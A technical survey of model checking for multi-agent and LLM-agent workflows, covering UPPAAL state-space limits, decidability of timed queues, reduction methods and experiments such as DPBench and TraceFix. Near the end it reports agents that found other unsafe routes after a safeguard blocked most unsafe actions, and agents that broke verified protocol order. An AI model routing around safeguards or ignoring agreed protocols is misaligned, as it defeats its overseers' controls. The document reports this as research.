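Small additions to the messages can greatly increase the number of states. If each message carries one of five task numbers, so that the planner can recognise old results, the four message types become 20, and a single queue has 8,421 possible contents instead of 85.

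Each message that can expire also needs its own clock, and then the order in which agents sent the messages matters. When five queues are full with three messages each, the order within each queue is fixed, but the 15 messages could still have entered the queues in about 168 million orders, each of which may produce its own zone. Lamport suspected that the same kind of growth caused UPPAAL's failures when many messages were in transit.

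### Queues without a limit

If queues can grow without limit, the problem can become undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer for every model. Two agents with a queue in each direction can use the queues as a computer's memory. One agent sends out the stored symbols, and the other sends them back with small changes. Even without clocks, the pair can carry out any computation this way, so a general test for whether they ever reach a given state would solve the halting problem.

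Whether an algorithm can decide reachability depends on which agents have queues to which others. *Reachability of Communicating Timed Processes* (Clemente, Herbreteau and colleagues, 2012) proves that, in dense time, reachability is decidable if and only if the queues form no cycle, even when their directions are ignored. This assumes that a receiver cannot test whether its queue is empty. A pipeline, in which each agent passes its work to the next, satisfies the condition. The ordinary hand-off between a planner and a coder does not, because the task queue to the coder and the result queue back form a cycle.

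The condition becomes stricter when agents can do more with their queues. Many agent programs check the inbox and do something else if it is empty. Some also discard a message once it is too old, which Clemente (2018), in *Decidability of Timed Communicating Automata*, models by giving each message its own clocks. The exact conditions are as follows, where a connected part is a group of agents that queues link together, directly or through other agents:

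| Time | Special tests | An algorithm exists if and only if | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | the queues form no cycle | Clemente and colleagues |
| dense | none | the queues form no cycle | Clemente and colleagues |
| whole steps | is the queue empty? | no cycle, and at most one queue with this test in each connected part | Clemente and colleagues |
| dense | is the message older or newer than a limit? | no cycle, and at most one queue with this test in each connected part | Clemente |

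Reachability is therefore undecidable for a three-agent pipeline in which both receiving agents discard old messages, but decidable for the same pipeline if messages never expire. According to *Communicating Timed Processes with Perfect Timed Channels* (2017), if two automata can read common clocks, a single queue whose messages have ages is enough to make reachability undecidable, even in discrete time.

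Krcal and Yi had earlier found, in *Communicating Timed Automata*, that two timed automata with one queue are equivalent to a machine with a single counter, for which the problem is decidable, but that three in a line with two queues have the power of a Turing machine. Without time, such a line is no more powerful than a finite-state machine. Clemente and colleagues traced the difference not to time alone but to an additional rule in the timed model that an automaton cannot take any internal step while it has a message to receive. Without the rule, the line of three remains decidable. The rule matters for agents because a program that always empties its inbox before doing anything else follows it.

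A decidable problem can still require a lot of computation. For networks of queues without cycles, the untimed problem is PSPACE-complete. With time, it is at least as hard as reachability in Petri nets, which is EXPSPACE-hard, so the worst cases need memory exponential in the size of the model.

UPPAAL avoids undecidability because its variables and arrays have fixed sizes. The modeller has to choose a depth for each queue, and the proof covers the real system only if the real queue never needs more. The model can test this itself. It sets a variable `overflow` to true whenever an agent tries to send to a full queue, and the engineer checks

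`A[] not overflow`

If the query passes with a queue depth of three, no run of the model puts a fourth message in the queue, so removing the limit would not change the model's behavior. If the query fails, the engineer can try a greater depth, but there is no general method for determining whether any depth will be enough.

A short queue may also not represent how a longer one behaves. In untimed networks without cycles, single-message queues are enough to decide reachability, because each receiver can take a message as soon as it arrives. Clemente and colleagues give a timed counterexample in which one process may send any number of messages during the first time unit, and the other can receive only after that unit ends. A coder that sends progress messages while the planner is busy behaves like this, and the queue length needed depends on how fast the coder can send.

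### Retries

Retries increase nearly all of these factors. If each of ten agents may retry three times, the model needs ten counters with values from 0 to 3, which have about a million combinations. Each retry also restarts a timer, which can put the agents' timers in a new order. If the waiting time doubles after each failure, the largest constant rises too. A 30-second timeout that doubles three times reaches 240 seconds, which raises the clock's factor in the region bound from 62 to 482. This increase matters far less to a checker that uses zones.

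A retry can also fill a queue. If the planner in variant B posts its task to an inbox after every timeout, the stuck coder never reads the copies, and an inbox of any fixed size eventually overflows. A limit of three attempts prevents this, because the coder's inbox then never holds more than three copies. The model's counters also need limits. Clemente and colleagues use the classical result that reachability is undecidable for a machine that has just two unlimited counters and can test them for zero. A workflow that counted unfinished tasks and unread messages without limit, and acted when either count reached zero, would have the two counters such a machine needs.

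### Conversation history

A language model chooses its next action based on the whole conversation so far. If the model of the workflow stored that history, even in a very simplified form, the number of states would grow exponentially with the number of messages. With four types of message, there are about 1.1 trillion possible histories of 20 messages. Real messages contain free text, so the true number is far larger.

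The free choice in the hand-off model avoids this, because a single location covers all histories. A modeller can add back facts that coordination depends on, such as whether the coder has already received an answer. Each yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so ten of them can multiply it by up to 1,024. It is therefore better to start with no history and add a fact only when leaving it out causes a false alarm.

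### Agents created at run time

Some workflows create new agents while they run. A planner may start two coders for one task and seven for another, and each coder may start its own helpers. If the planner starts three agents, and each new agent starts three more until there are three levels below the planner, the workflow has 40 agents, including the planner.

For an exhaustive search, an UPPAAL model needs a fixed number of automata. If a workflow creates agents as it runs, the usual solution is to include a pool of inactive agents in the model and activate one whenever the workflow creates an agent. The inactive location gives each coder four locations instead of three, so a pool of ten coders has about a million combinations of locations. If the coders are interchangeable, most of these combinations differ only in which coder is doing what, but a checker that treats each coder separately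 will still search them all. The workflow also needs a rule for what happens when no inactive agents are left, and the model must follow the same rule.

The resulting proof applies only up to the size of the pool, because one more agent can introduce a deadlock. Suppose a platform lets three agents run at once, and each coder keeps its place while it waits for a helper it has created. With two coders, one place is always left for a helper, so the helpers take turns and both coders finish. With three coders, waiting coders can fill all three places, so no helper can start and no coder can finish. A check with two coders would therefore pass even though three coders can deadlock.

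Proving a property for every possible number of agents is the subject of a separate field, parameterized verification. The problem is undecidable in general, though algorithms exist for some restricted classes of systems. For most agent workflows, it is simpler to limit the number of agents in the code that creates them and check the model at every number up to that limit.

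## Measured limits of UPPAAL and of the methods that shrink the search

A pool of ten coders with four locations each has about a million combinations of locations. If the coders are interchangeable, only the number in each location matters, which leaves 286 combinations. Researchers have measured such savings, and the sizes at which UPPAAL still fails, in models of conveyor belts, elections, quarries and computer networks. Like agent workflows, these systems consist of processes that wait for one another under time limits.

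### Interchangeable agents

In the conveyor-belt model of Dolog and colleagues, UPPAAL had checked three black and three red boxes with separate names. To check more boxes, Claude numbered them and their timers with scalar sets, which are types whose values can be compared for equality but not ordered. UPPAAL can therefore store a single state for all the ways of naming the boxes. Five black and three red boxes then took 20,160 states, and eight black and three red ones took 69,745. Each check took at most 14 seconds.

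Declaring the scalar sets was not enough, because the model had a function that gave each black box the lowest-numbered unused timer, which made the timers distinguishable. Claude replaced it with a free choice of any unused timer. A workflow model would need the same change if its planner always picked the first idle coder on a list. Coders with different tools or time limits are not interchangeable, but a model can have one scalar set for each kind of coder.

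Symmetry reduction neither hides deadlocks nor adds false ones. Swapping the names of two identical coders doesn't change what can happen next, so a state is a deadlock exactly when the renamed state is one. The query must also treat the coders alike, for example by referring to all of them or to any one of them.

Claude also argued that eight timers are enough for any number of black boxes. A timer runs for 75 time units and boxes arrive at least 10 units apart, so at most eight timers run at once. Dolog and colleagues point out that Claude's argument is not a proof. The check with eight black boxes does not test the claim, because each box has its own timer, so a real test would need a ninth box.

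### Mistakes by the language model

UPPAAi's developers describe seven sessions, one for each case, and call their conclusions judgements rather than measurements. The belt session lasted 17 minutes and took the model further than the developers ever had themselves. The sessions also show which of a language model's mistakes the checker can detect.

The model of Fischer's protocol enforces the time limit on writing with both an invariant on the location and a guard on the edge that leaves it. Claude predicted that removing the invariant would let two processes get access at once. UPPAAL showed that access remained exclusive but that the model could now deadlock in six steps, because all six processes can wait too long to satisfy their guards and get stuck.

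A case from computer networking needed a much larger search. Claude modelled schedules that tell a network switch when to let each kind of traffic through, for two senders, a switch and a receiver. The largest of about 115 runs took 7 million states and 1.3 GB of memory. Claude also built a version for random sampling, and comparing the two methods exposed several errors:

- Claude expected one in 64 combinations of clock errors to cause a missed deadline. Sampling put the probability between 0.027 and 0.038, about twice as high, and the exhaustive search then found a second failing combination.
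- Three sampling results conflicted with the exhaustive verdicts or with predictions. In each case the sampling version was at fault; in one, an event that should have happened never could.
- In one schedule, the gap that protects urgent traffic was one time unit too short. Only 3 of 2,000 random runs missed the deadline, while the exhaustive search found the fault in half a second.

The result also depended on how clock error was modeled. With a fixed error for each device, one schedule tolerated errors of up to 2 time units. A version with an independent error at every event produced violations even for perfect clocks. Agents on one machine share a clock, so a model that gives each of their timeouts a separate error could produce the same false violations.

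UPPAAL cannot detect wrong abstractions or weakened queries, which Dolog and colleagues warn about. For instance, their belt property would hold trivially in a model that never comes to rest, so they also checked that the model could reach the intended final state. The deliberately broken versions failed as they should, but they sometimes also removed a red box from the belt, and nobody explained why.

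A system can also satisfy a property without being useful. In a storm-water pond case, a controller that set the outlet at random caused overflows about as rarely as a learned one, but it did so by keeping the pond nearly empty. Similarly, a planner could avoid deadlock by refusing every task that needs a second agent.

### What each added agent costs

In *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim, Jamroga and colleagues (2025) used UPPAAL to check a simplified model of Estonian elections. Each voter registers for postal, internet or paper voting, then votes or abstains. The three methods have different time windows. A coercer may punish voters who disobey. One query checks whether a voter can avoid punishment only by abstaining, as the coercer demands.

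With one candidate, each added voter multiplied the number of symbolic states by about 50. Four voters took 13 million states, 59 seconds and 1.2 GB, and five exhausted the machine's 32 GB. At the same growth rate, five voters would have required about 60 GB, so twice the memory might have been enough for five but not for six. Going from one candidate to three multiplied the states for four voters by six, and letting people change their votes lowered the limit to three voters.

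These figures are for queries that hold. When voters could change their votes, the query about abstaining failed, and UPPAAL always found a counterexample in less than a second. A search too large to complete may therefore still be worth starting, since it can find a deadlock long before it runs out of memory.

*TAMAA*, by Gu, Enoiu and Seceleanu, uses UPPAAL to plan the work of autonomous vehicles. The planner checks whether the vehicles can finish a job within a time limit, and the run that UPPAAL returns is the plan. *Combining Model Checking and Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Mission Planning*, by Gu, Enoiu and colleagues, reports that planning for four vehicles in a quarry with six destinations took 2,058,132 states and 5.6 hours. Planning for five exhausted the memory of a laptop with 16 GB. A state count alone is a poor guide to running time. The search for four vehicles had fewer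 states than the election with four voters but took over 300 times as long, perhaps partly because it looked for the fastest plan.

TAMAA's plans assume a fixed duration for every task and journey. A plan that works for every duration within given limits is harder to find, because it must specify what to do next in each situation that may arise. UPPAAL's game solver found such plans for two vehicles in the same quarry but ran out of memory with three. *Verifiable Strategy Synthesis for Multiple Autonomous Agents*, by Gu, Jensen and colleagues, reports results for five vehicles on a map with only three destinations, after 33 million states and 54 minutes, but none for six. Adding destinations increased the number of states and the time needed much less than adding vehicles did. With two vehicles and ten destinations, the solver needed 586,124 states and 3.9 seconds.

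### Leaving out variables

Kim and colleagues reduce a model by removing variables from its automata before the search. Their program works out which values a variable might have in each location, then replaces every edge that involves the variable with one copy for each of those values. The reduction took less than a second in every case because the program never builds the full state space.

The table gives the number of symbolic states for the election with one candidate. The model in the middle column leaves out the voters' chosen voting methods. The model in the last column also leaves out the record of voting and punishment for every voter except one.

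| Voters | Full model | No voting methods | Record for one voter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,500 | 740 | 470 |
| 3 | 270,000 | 14,000 | 5,300 |
| 4 | 13 million | 250,000 | 58,000 |
| 5 | out of memory | 4.4 million | 620,000 |
| 6 | out of memory | 77 million | 6.3 million |
| 7 | out of memory | out of memory | 64 million |

The strongest reduction lowered the growth per voter from a factor of about 50 to about 10. Checking the model with seven voters took 14 minutes and used 5.4 GB of memory, but adding a second candidate exhausted the memory again.

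Removing only the vote count did not reduce the number of states, presumably because the count can be computed from the voters' own records, so no two states differed only in the count. Kim and colleagues see no easy way to choose automatically which variables to remove, and recommend asking someone who knows the system. In an agent workflow, a modeller might keep one coder's retry counter and remove the other coders' counters. Those coders could then retry forever in the model, so a query that requires every task to finish might fail even though the real workflow always finishes.

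This kind of reduction can hide a deadlock. Suppose two coding agents each hold a file that the other needs, one of the files is the database schema, and the modeller removes the variable that records who holds it. The reduction copies the edge for taking the schema with that variable fixed at "free", so the copy has no condition left to check. The waiting agent can then take the schema while the other agent still holds it, and the deadlock disappears. The reduced model may also have deadlocks in states that the original cannot reach.

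For these reasons, neither verdict of `A[] not deadlock` on the reduced model can be assumed to hold for the original. Kim and colleagues prove that certain properties of all runs carry over from the reduced model to the original, but they consider only runs that never get stuck. An engineer can still use the reduced model to rule out a particular stuck combination of locations, such as `Planner.Idle && Coder.WaitAnswer`. Every step of the original has a counterpart in the reduced model, so any combination that the reduced model never reaches is also unreachable in the original.

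Shrinking a model has a similar drawback. In one of the UPPAAi cases, Claude shortened the lanes in a lane-changing model for cars from 700 units to 120 to make the state space small enough to search exhaustively. The exhaustive result covers only the short lanes, and Claude tested the full model by sampling.

### Checking a fixed plan

The search also shrinks if the agents follow a plan. MCRL, a successor to TAMAA, first runs random simulations of the vehicles, and a learning algorithm scores each action by how soon the vehicles finish after taking it. UPPAAL then checks the model exhaustively, but explores only the highest-scoring action whenever a vehicle has a choice. Durations can still vary, so the check covers every delay within the limits.

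Gu and colleagues used this method to handle six vehicles in 7.9 minutes on the map where the game solver ran out of memory. The method did badly on long jobs because random runs seldom reached the end, which left the algorithm little to learn from. It took 34 minutes for two vehicles and ten destinations, compared with 3.9 seconds for the solver. Fewer than 10% of attempts in that case produced a complete plan, and a failed attempt doesn't show that no plan exists.

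The final check is essential because learned plans are not guaranteed to be correct, as Gu, Jensen and colleagues (2022) point out. If the check shows that every run under the plan finishes the job, no deadlock can occur before the job is finished. But the proof applies only to vehicles that follow the plan, and the same vehicles might deadlock if they acted freely.

*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (2025) reports a larger gain for trained agents in a game without clocks. Ordinary model checking handled 23 agents, with 100,663,296 states, but ran out of memory with 24. A checker that queried the trained agents for their actions while building the model could handle more than 100 agents.

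A language-model agent has no such fixed action for each state, because its output depends on the text it has read and can differ between identical calls. A fixed plan helps in an agent workflow only where ordinary code makes the decision, such as in a router that assigns tasks from a table. The UPPAAL model has to leave every other choice open.

### Actors that finish one message at a time

In UPPAAL, a model of an inbox needs one synchronisation to put a message in and another to take it out. Any other agent may act between the two steps, which adds states that a direct hand-off would not have. Khamespanah, Sirjani and colleagues say in *Floating Time Transition System* that these extra synchronisations dramatically increase the number of states.

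Khamespanah and colleagues instead use Timed Rebeca, the actor language with built-in inboxes. An actor takes a message, runs the code for it, called a handler, to the end, and then takes the next. Suppose a coder's handler reads a task for 5 seconds, sends a progress message, works for another 10 seconds and sends the result. An ordinary search stops at each delay so that other actors can act. Khamespanah and colleagues run the whole handler as a single step and advance only the coder's own time by 15 seconds. The two messages carry their arrival times, so the planner still receives them at the right moments.

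They compared the two kinds of search on four models:

| Model | States, ordinary search | States, separate times | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler of the data-processing system Hadoop, 32 actors | 11,030 | 1,300 | 6 s to under 1 s |
| Wireless sensor network, largest version | 57,620 | 28,190 | 64 s to 16 s |
| Ticket sales, 10 actors | 582,000 | 408,000 | 24 s to 18 s |
| Wireless protocol, 3 nodes | 61,000 | 59,000 | 153 s to 122 s |

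Running each handler as a single step reduces the number of states more when the handlers contain delays. The scheduler's handlers contain many, so the ordinary search splits them into many pieces. The wireless protocol's handlers contain none, and running them as single steps reduced the number of states by only about 3%.

The method requires actors that share no variables, never block while sending or receiving, and finish one handler before starting another. A planner that calls a subagent and can do nothing until the subagent returns breaks the no-blocking rule. A modeller can split such a planner into one handler that sends the task and another that processes the result, with a variable that records whether the planner is waiting. If the real planner never reads questions, a third handler can discard them.

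The proof that both searches agree also leaves out handlers that make free choices, such as whether a coder returns a result or a question. The coder can make this choice through messages instead, because when several are ready in an inbox, the search tries taking each one first. The coder sends itself two messages with the same arrival time, one meaning "result" and the other "question", then acts on whichever it takes first and ignores the other. Durations need similar treatment because a delay in Timed Rebeca is a single whole number. For example, a coder that works for 5 to 20 seconds has 16 possible durations in whole seconds.

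*Timed Rebeca schedulability and deadlock freedom analysis* (Khamespanah, Sirjani and colleagues, 2015) defines a deadlock as a state in which no actor has any message left to handle. Giving each actor its own local time doesn't change whether the search finds a deadlock, because the actors take the same messages at the same times as in a search with one shared time. Nothing can change once no messages are left, so the actors' variables in that state show whether the workflow finished or got stuck. A monitor that sends itself a message every ten seconds always leaves a message to handle, so it hides the deadlock, as it does in UPPAAL. The method is also unsuitable for questions about what two agents are doing at the same moment, since the actors in one state may be at different times.

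### Separate times for timed automata

Govind and colleagues measured the effect of local times on ordinary timed automata, using a prototype of TChecker on a 2013 laptop with a 90-second limit. One of their models resembles an agent workflow with timeouts. In it, philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. A philosopher who has the left fork but cannot get the right one within a fixed time puts the left one back.

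UPPAAL checked a model of seven dining philosophers in 35 seconds, storing 38,179 symbolic states, and exceeded the time limit with eight. With local times, checking seven took 0.3 seconds and 2,627 stored states, and checking ten took 30 seconds and 76,725 states. The number of states still roughly tripled with each added philosopher, and the time more than quadrupled. At that rate, eleven would take over two minutes.

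The results varied widely between models. In a model where processes compete for a single resource, local times reduced the states for six processes from 11,743 to 256. In the Critical Region model with four processes, the new search stored about half as many states as UPPAAL but took 2.4 seconds instead of 1.5. Fischer's protocol and two network protocols showed no gain. In Fischer's protocol, each process writes its number over the previous one, so changing the order of two writes changes the final number, and the search has no matching states to merge. Agents that overwrite a shared "last edited by" field would have the same problem, but agents that work privately between hand-offs could benefit.

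The published method handles only automata without invariants, so it cannot directly check the hand-off between the planner and the coder. Without the invariants that make the coder act in time, the search would report a stuck state in variant D even with a 31-second planner timeout.

Govind and colleagues prove their search correct only for reachability, so an engineer looking for a deadlock must again name the stuck combination of states in the query.

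### Sizes reached

No single number of agents marks the limit. In the table, the largest size that worked ranges from 4 voters to 32 actors, and the 32-actor model had the fewest states. The last column gives the next size tried. A dash means the source reports no figure or no larger attempt.

| Model | Method | Largest size checked | States | Time | Next size tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conveyor belt | UPPAAL, named boxes | 3 black, 3 red boxes | – | – | 5 black: time limit |
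| Conveyor belt | UPPAAL, symmetry | 8 black, 3 red boxes | 69,745 | up to 14 s | – |
| Network schedule | UPPAAL | 4 devices | 7 million | – | – |
| Election, 1 candidate | UPPAAL | 4 voters | 13 million | 59 s | 5: out of memory (32 GB) |
| Election, 1 candidate | UPPAAL, fewer variables | 7 voters | 64 million | 14 min | 2 candidates: out of memory |
| Quarry, 6 destinations | UPPAAL | 4 vehicles | 2.1 million | 5.6 h | 5: out of memory (16 GB) |
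| Quarry, 3 destinations | UPPAAL's game solver | 5 vehicles | 33 million | 54 min | 6: out of memory (16 GB) |
| Philosophers | UPPAAL | 7 | 38,179 | 35 s | 8: over 90 s |
| Philosophers | TChecker, local times | 10 | 76,725 | 30 s | – |
| Hadoop scheduler | Timed Rebeca, separate times | 32 actors | 1,300 | under 1 s | – |
| Ticket sales | Timed Rebeca, separate times | 10 actors | 408,000 | 18 s | – |
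| Game without clocks | ordinary model checking | 23 agents | 101 million | – | 24: out of memory |

The growth from one size to the next is more informative than the number of agents. An engineer can check a workflow with two, three and four coders, then use the growth in state counts and memory use to estimate which size will no longer fit in memory. The estimate may be too optimistic, because the growth factor can rise. In the ticket model, adding the last three customers one at a time multiplied the number of states by 5.8, 6.9 and then 7.9.

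## Experiments and proofs for language-model agents

The philosophers that UPPAAL and TChecker checked were automata with fixed rules. Hasan and BusiReddyGari replaced them with language models to measure how often agents get stuck when nobody gives them a protocol.

### Language models as dining philosophers

In DPBench, a benchmark from February 2026, five agents share five forks, and each needs both neighbouring forks to eat. An episode lasts up to 30 steps. At each step, an agent sees who holds its two forks, then chooses to take the left fork, take the right fork, put down whatever it holds, or wait. An agent with both forks eats automatically, and both forks become free again. If two agents reach for the same fork at once, the lower-numbered agent gets it.

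With a neutral prompt, no messages and all agents acting at once, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of episodes, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, Grok 4.1 in 70%, Llama 4 Maverick in 77% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Agents that chose their actions at random deadlocked in 13%. Each rate comes from only 20 or 30 episodes, so GPT-5.2 may have done no worse than the random agents, but the other four models did worse. This is probably because five copies of one model, given the same prompt, tend to make the same choice at the same moment. If all five take the left fork first, none of them can get a right fork.

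DPBench defines deadlock more loosely than UPPAAL. It records a deadlock as soon as every agent holds one fork, even though any agent could still put its fork down. An accurate model of the game would therefore satisfy `A[] not deadlock`. To find DPBench's kind of deadlock, an engineer would have to check whether that state is reachable.

DPBench also counts an episode as a deadlock if it reaches step 30 before everyone has eaten enough. When the agents acted one at a time, most models never deadlocked, but Claude Opus 4.5 did in 60% of episodes. Those episodes ran out of time without the usual circular wait. Claude spent about 36% of its actions waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini.

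Hasan and BusiReddyGari then kept Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had done worst, and changed the protocol around it:

| Change | Deadlock rate | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 30 |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% | 30 |
| Three rounds | 0% | 20 |
| Five rounds | 5% | 20 |
| Prompt: think about what the others will do | 5% | 20 |
| Prompt: vary the timing at random | 0% | 20 |
| Prompt: even-numbered agents take the right fork first, odd-numbered the left | 0% | 20 |
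| Ten agents instead of five | 10% | 30 |

One round of messages made almost no difference. The agents announce their plans and then act, so they can all react to the announcements in the same way without seeing each other's reactions. With three rounds, they can revise their plans before acting. Even then, Gemini's agents did what they had announced only 76% of the time, and the discussion took four to five times as many model calls.

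The prompts about timing and fork order both gave a deadlock rate of 0%, but a model checker would give different results for them. Agents that vary their timing can still all take their left forks in the same step, so the search would find the deadlock. Under the fork-order rule, an agent holding only one fork must hold its first choice, which is the right fork for some agents and the left for others. Five agents can hold one fork each only if they all hold the left one or all hold the right one, so the deadlock is unreachable if every agent follows the rule. The experiment alone cannot establish this, because 20 episodes without a deadlock are compatible with a true rate of up to 16%.

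The lower rate with ten agents has a similar explanation. To deadlock, all ten would have to hold one fork each at the same moment, and a single agent out of step prevents this. Llama's rate also fell, from 77% to 17%. A model checker would report that deadlock is possible with either five or ten agents, since it needs to find only one run that deadlocks. In most workflows two agents are enough for a circular wait, so the result does not mean that larger workflows are safer.

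### Repairing a protocol with counterexamples

No published study appears to have used UPPAAL to check running language-model agents. Dolog and colleagues had a language model build the models, and the voters of Kim and colleagues are simple automata. The closest experiment, published in May 2026, uses TLC, the untimed checker for TLA+. Xia and colleagues call their system TraceFix, and it works as follows:

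1. Claude Opus 4.6 reads a description of a task and lists the agents, the shared resources, and the channels between agents with the types of message each may carry.
2. Claude writes out each agent's coordination steps in PlusCal, a notation that translates into TLA+. Decisions that a language model will make at run time become free choices.
3. TLC searches the protocol for deadlocks, for two agents with the same lock, for locks that nobody released and for messages that nobody read. By default a channel may hold three messages, and TLC reports a fourth as a fault, so the limit cannot hide anything.
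4. If TLC finds a fault, Claude receives the counterexample and revises the steps.

When the protocol passes, each agent's steps go word for word into its prompt.

The 48 test tasks come from 16 kinds of work, including software development, medical consultation and drug discovery, and involve three to seven agents. Thirty protocols passed the first check, and the others needed one to four repairs. Only four of the protocols for the 16 hardest tasks passed the first check. Deadlocks caused 20 of the 29 repair attempts. Of the other nine, five were needed because TLC ran out of time, three because Claude made syntax errors, and one because a protocol left messages unread.

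All nine tasks with locks but no messages passed the first time. Claude had the agents request locks in alphabetical order, which is one of the remedies Coffman and colleagues described in 1971. All the protocols that failed involved messages.

In one of these, seven agents write a survey paper. Four researchers request figures from a data analyst and then submit their sections to a reviewer, who reports to an editor. In the first draft, the analyst answered one request from each researcher and stopped. TLC found a deadlock after 97 steps. The reviewer asks the fourth researcher for a revision, and the researcher sends a new request to the analyst, who has already stopped. The researcher then waits for the analyst, the reviewer for the researcher, and the editor for the reviewer. Claude's repair makes the analyst keep serving requests until every researcher has finished. The reviewer had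 a similar fault and needed a second repair.

The protocols ranged from 30 states to 7.7 million, and the repaired survey protocol was the largest. Xia and colleagues report that every check took less than a minute, and half took less than a second. In a task where agents only compete for locks, the count rose from 525 states for three agents to about 33,000 for five and 2.1 million for seven. That is about eight times as many states for each added agent, so at that rate nine agents would have roughly 130 million. Across different tasks, though, the number of agents is a poor guide to the number of states, since protocols with seven agents had anywhere from 12,000 to 7.7 million.

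These models have no clocks. A UPPAAL version with a timeout on every wait would need many clocks, so the short running times don't show that UPPAAL could check the same workflows.

### Verified protocols that still got stuck

Xia and colleagues next ran agents based on GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano through all 48 tasks, with simulated tools and, in two-thirds of the runs, one or two deliberate faults. They compared four ways of coordinating the agents, in 3,456 runs altogether. The results for GPT-5 mini, with 432 runs in each row, were as follows:

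| Coordination | Average share of objectives met | Runs that met all objectives | Deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared chat room, no locks or channels | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| Protocol in the prompts | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Protocol in the prompts, with a monitor | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Mediator that handles all locks and messages | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |

The monitor rejects any attempt to use a channel, lock or message type that the protocol doesn't declare. It rejected 1,354 attempts, about three per run. With GPT-5 nano, the weaker model, it rejected 2,350. Switching to GPT-5 nano lowered average completion by about 15 percentage points with the monitor or the mediator, and by 30 to 36 points without them.

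The monitor does not check the order of an agent's steps, which only the prompt specifies. Suppose a verified protocol tells two coding agents to take the database schema first and then the tests. If one agent takes the tests first, the monitor allows it, because the agent has permission to use both. If the other agent has already taken the schema, each now waits for the other. TLC's proof does not cover this run, because the first agent did not follow the protocol.

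Xia and colleagues propose to close this gap by having the monitor track each agent's current step. On their laboratory's website, they attribute the whole remaining 8.8% to the lack of control over step order, but livelock may also account for some of it. The published rate combines deadlock with livelock, and TLC did not check for livelock, so agents could have followed a verified protocol exactly and still looped without making progress.

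The mediator controls the agents more strictly by carrying out every lock and message operation for them. It had the lowest rate of deadlock or livelock, but fewer than half of its runs met every objective. The mediator could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly, whereas agents under the monitor could try something else. Dantas and colleagues describe a related problem in a study of agents that use tools to carry out transactions. A safeguard stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe ways to proceed, and in most settings they finished under 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. An engineer who restricts agents to prevent deadlock therefore needs to measure how many tasks they still finish.

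The comparison in the table does not isolate the effect of verification, because the chat room lacks the protocol, the locks and the channels all at once. Xia and colleagues isolated it in a second experiment by running, for each of 15 tasks, a protocol that had passed TLC's check and a version that had failed it, under the same monitor. Deadlock or livelock occurred in 42 of 135 runs (31.1%) with the failed protocols and 19 of 135 (14.1%) with the verified ones. Average completion was 72.6% with the failed protocols and 82.1% with the verified ones. The gap was smallest when nothing else went wrong and largest with injected faults, as one would expect if the remaining errors lie in rarely used retry paths.

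One of the failed protocols required a developer agent to hold the code repository while requesting the build server, and a testing agent to do the reverse. TLC found the circular wait, but none of the nine test runs with this protocol got stuck, so those runs alone would not have revealed the deadlock. The protocol still performed worse with two injected faults, meeting 71% of objectives compared with 100% for the repaired version.

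### Simplifying a protocol until the check finishes

When TLC ran out of time, the repair was to lower the limit on messages in a channel or to simplify the retries in the model. The agents' simulated environment kept the full retries, so the proof then applies to a protocol with fewer retries than the agents may make. Retries triggered the deadlock in the survey task. Xia and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, which they call semantic drift. In the paired experiment, one task that had exceeded TLC's time limit showed no difference between the failed and the verified protocol, and another showed only a moderate one.

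The loss comes from the modelling, so a faster checker would reduce it only by making fewer simplifications necessary.

The claim that every check took less than a minute needs some caution for the same reason. In a separate test that allowed five minutes per run, Xia and colleagues tried channel limits of three, five and seven messages on five of the hardest tasks. Four tasks passed at every limit. The fifth, a manufacturing task with seven agents, timed out at all of them, including the default of three. The version of this task that passed within a minute presumably had a lower limit or simpler retries.

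### Deadlock-free programs without a search

Some checks don't explore the combinations of agents' states. *Agentproof* extracts a single graph from a workflow written for LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google's Agent Development Kit, and looks for faults such as steps with no way out. It takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. A step with no way out is a deadlock if the workflow runs one step at a time. But two agents running concurrently can deadlock by waiting for each other even when each has a way out in the graph, so this check may miss the deadlock.

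*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (April 2026) avoids the search in a different way. The developer writes one program for the whole workflow, and a tool called ZipperGen derives each agent's program from it in a step called projection. An instruction for the planner to send a task to the coder becomes a send in the planner's program and a receive in the coder's. The corresponding message sequence chart has a vertical line for each agent and an arrow for each message.

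A workflow can fail even when every send has a matching receive, because agents work at different speeds. In an example from the paper, a planner sends a plan to an executor and sometimes also to a reviewer. Both report to an orchestrator, which should read the review before the result. If the orchestrator reads whatever arrives first, it may take the result while the reviewer is still working and then be unable to complete the workflow as written. ZipperGen prevents this with control messages, which the planner uses to tell the orchestrator whether to wait for a review first.

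The theorem says that the derived programs cannot get stuck in the following sense. Let $[\![D]\!]$ be the set of complete runs of the agents' programs $D$, and $[\![D]\!]_{\text{pref}}$ the set of partial runs. Then

$$\forall M \in [\![D]\!]_{\text{pref}} \;\; \exists M' \in [\![D]\!] : \; M \preceq M',$$

where $M \preceq M'$ means that $M$ is a beginning of $M'$. In other words, the agents can always still finish, whatever they have done so far.

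The theorem gives a stronger guarantee than `A[] not deadlock`. It also excludes partial deadlocks, because a complete run requires every agent to finish. The equivalent query, `A[] E<> finished`, is nested, so UPPAAL cannot check it. The theorem does not rule out livelock, because a loop that could end after any round satisfies the guarantee even if the language model never ends it.

The proof covers each way of building a workflow from smaller ones. The hardest case is one part followed by another, because a fast agent may have started the second part while a slow one is still in the first. The key step shows that the slow agents can always finish the first part in a way that fits what the fast ones have already done. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the proof.

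No state space appears anywhere in this method. For a workflow with $|P|$ instructions and $n$ agents, the derived programs together have at most

$$n|P| + 2(n-1)|P|$$

instructions. For ten agents and 100 instructions that is 2,800, compared with about a million combinations of locations for the pool of ten coders.

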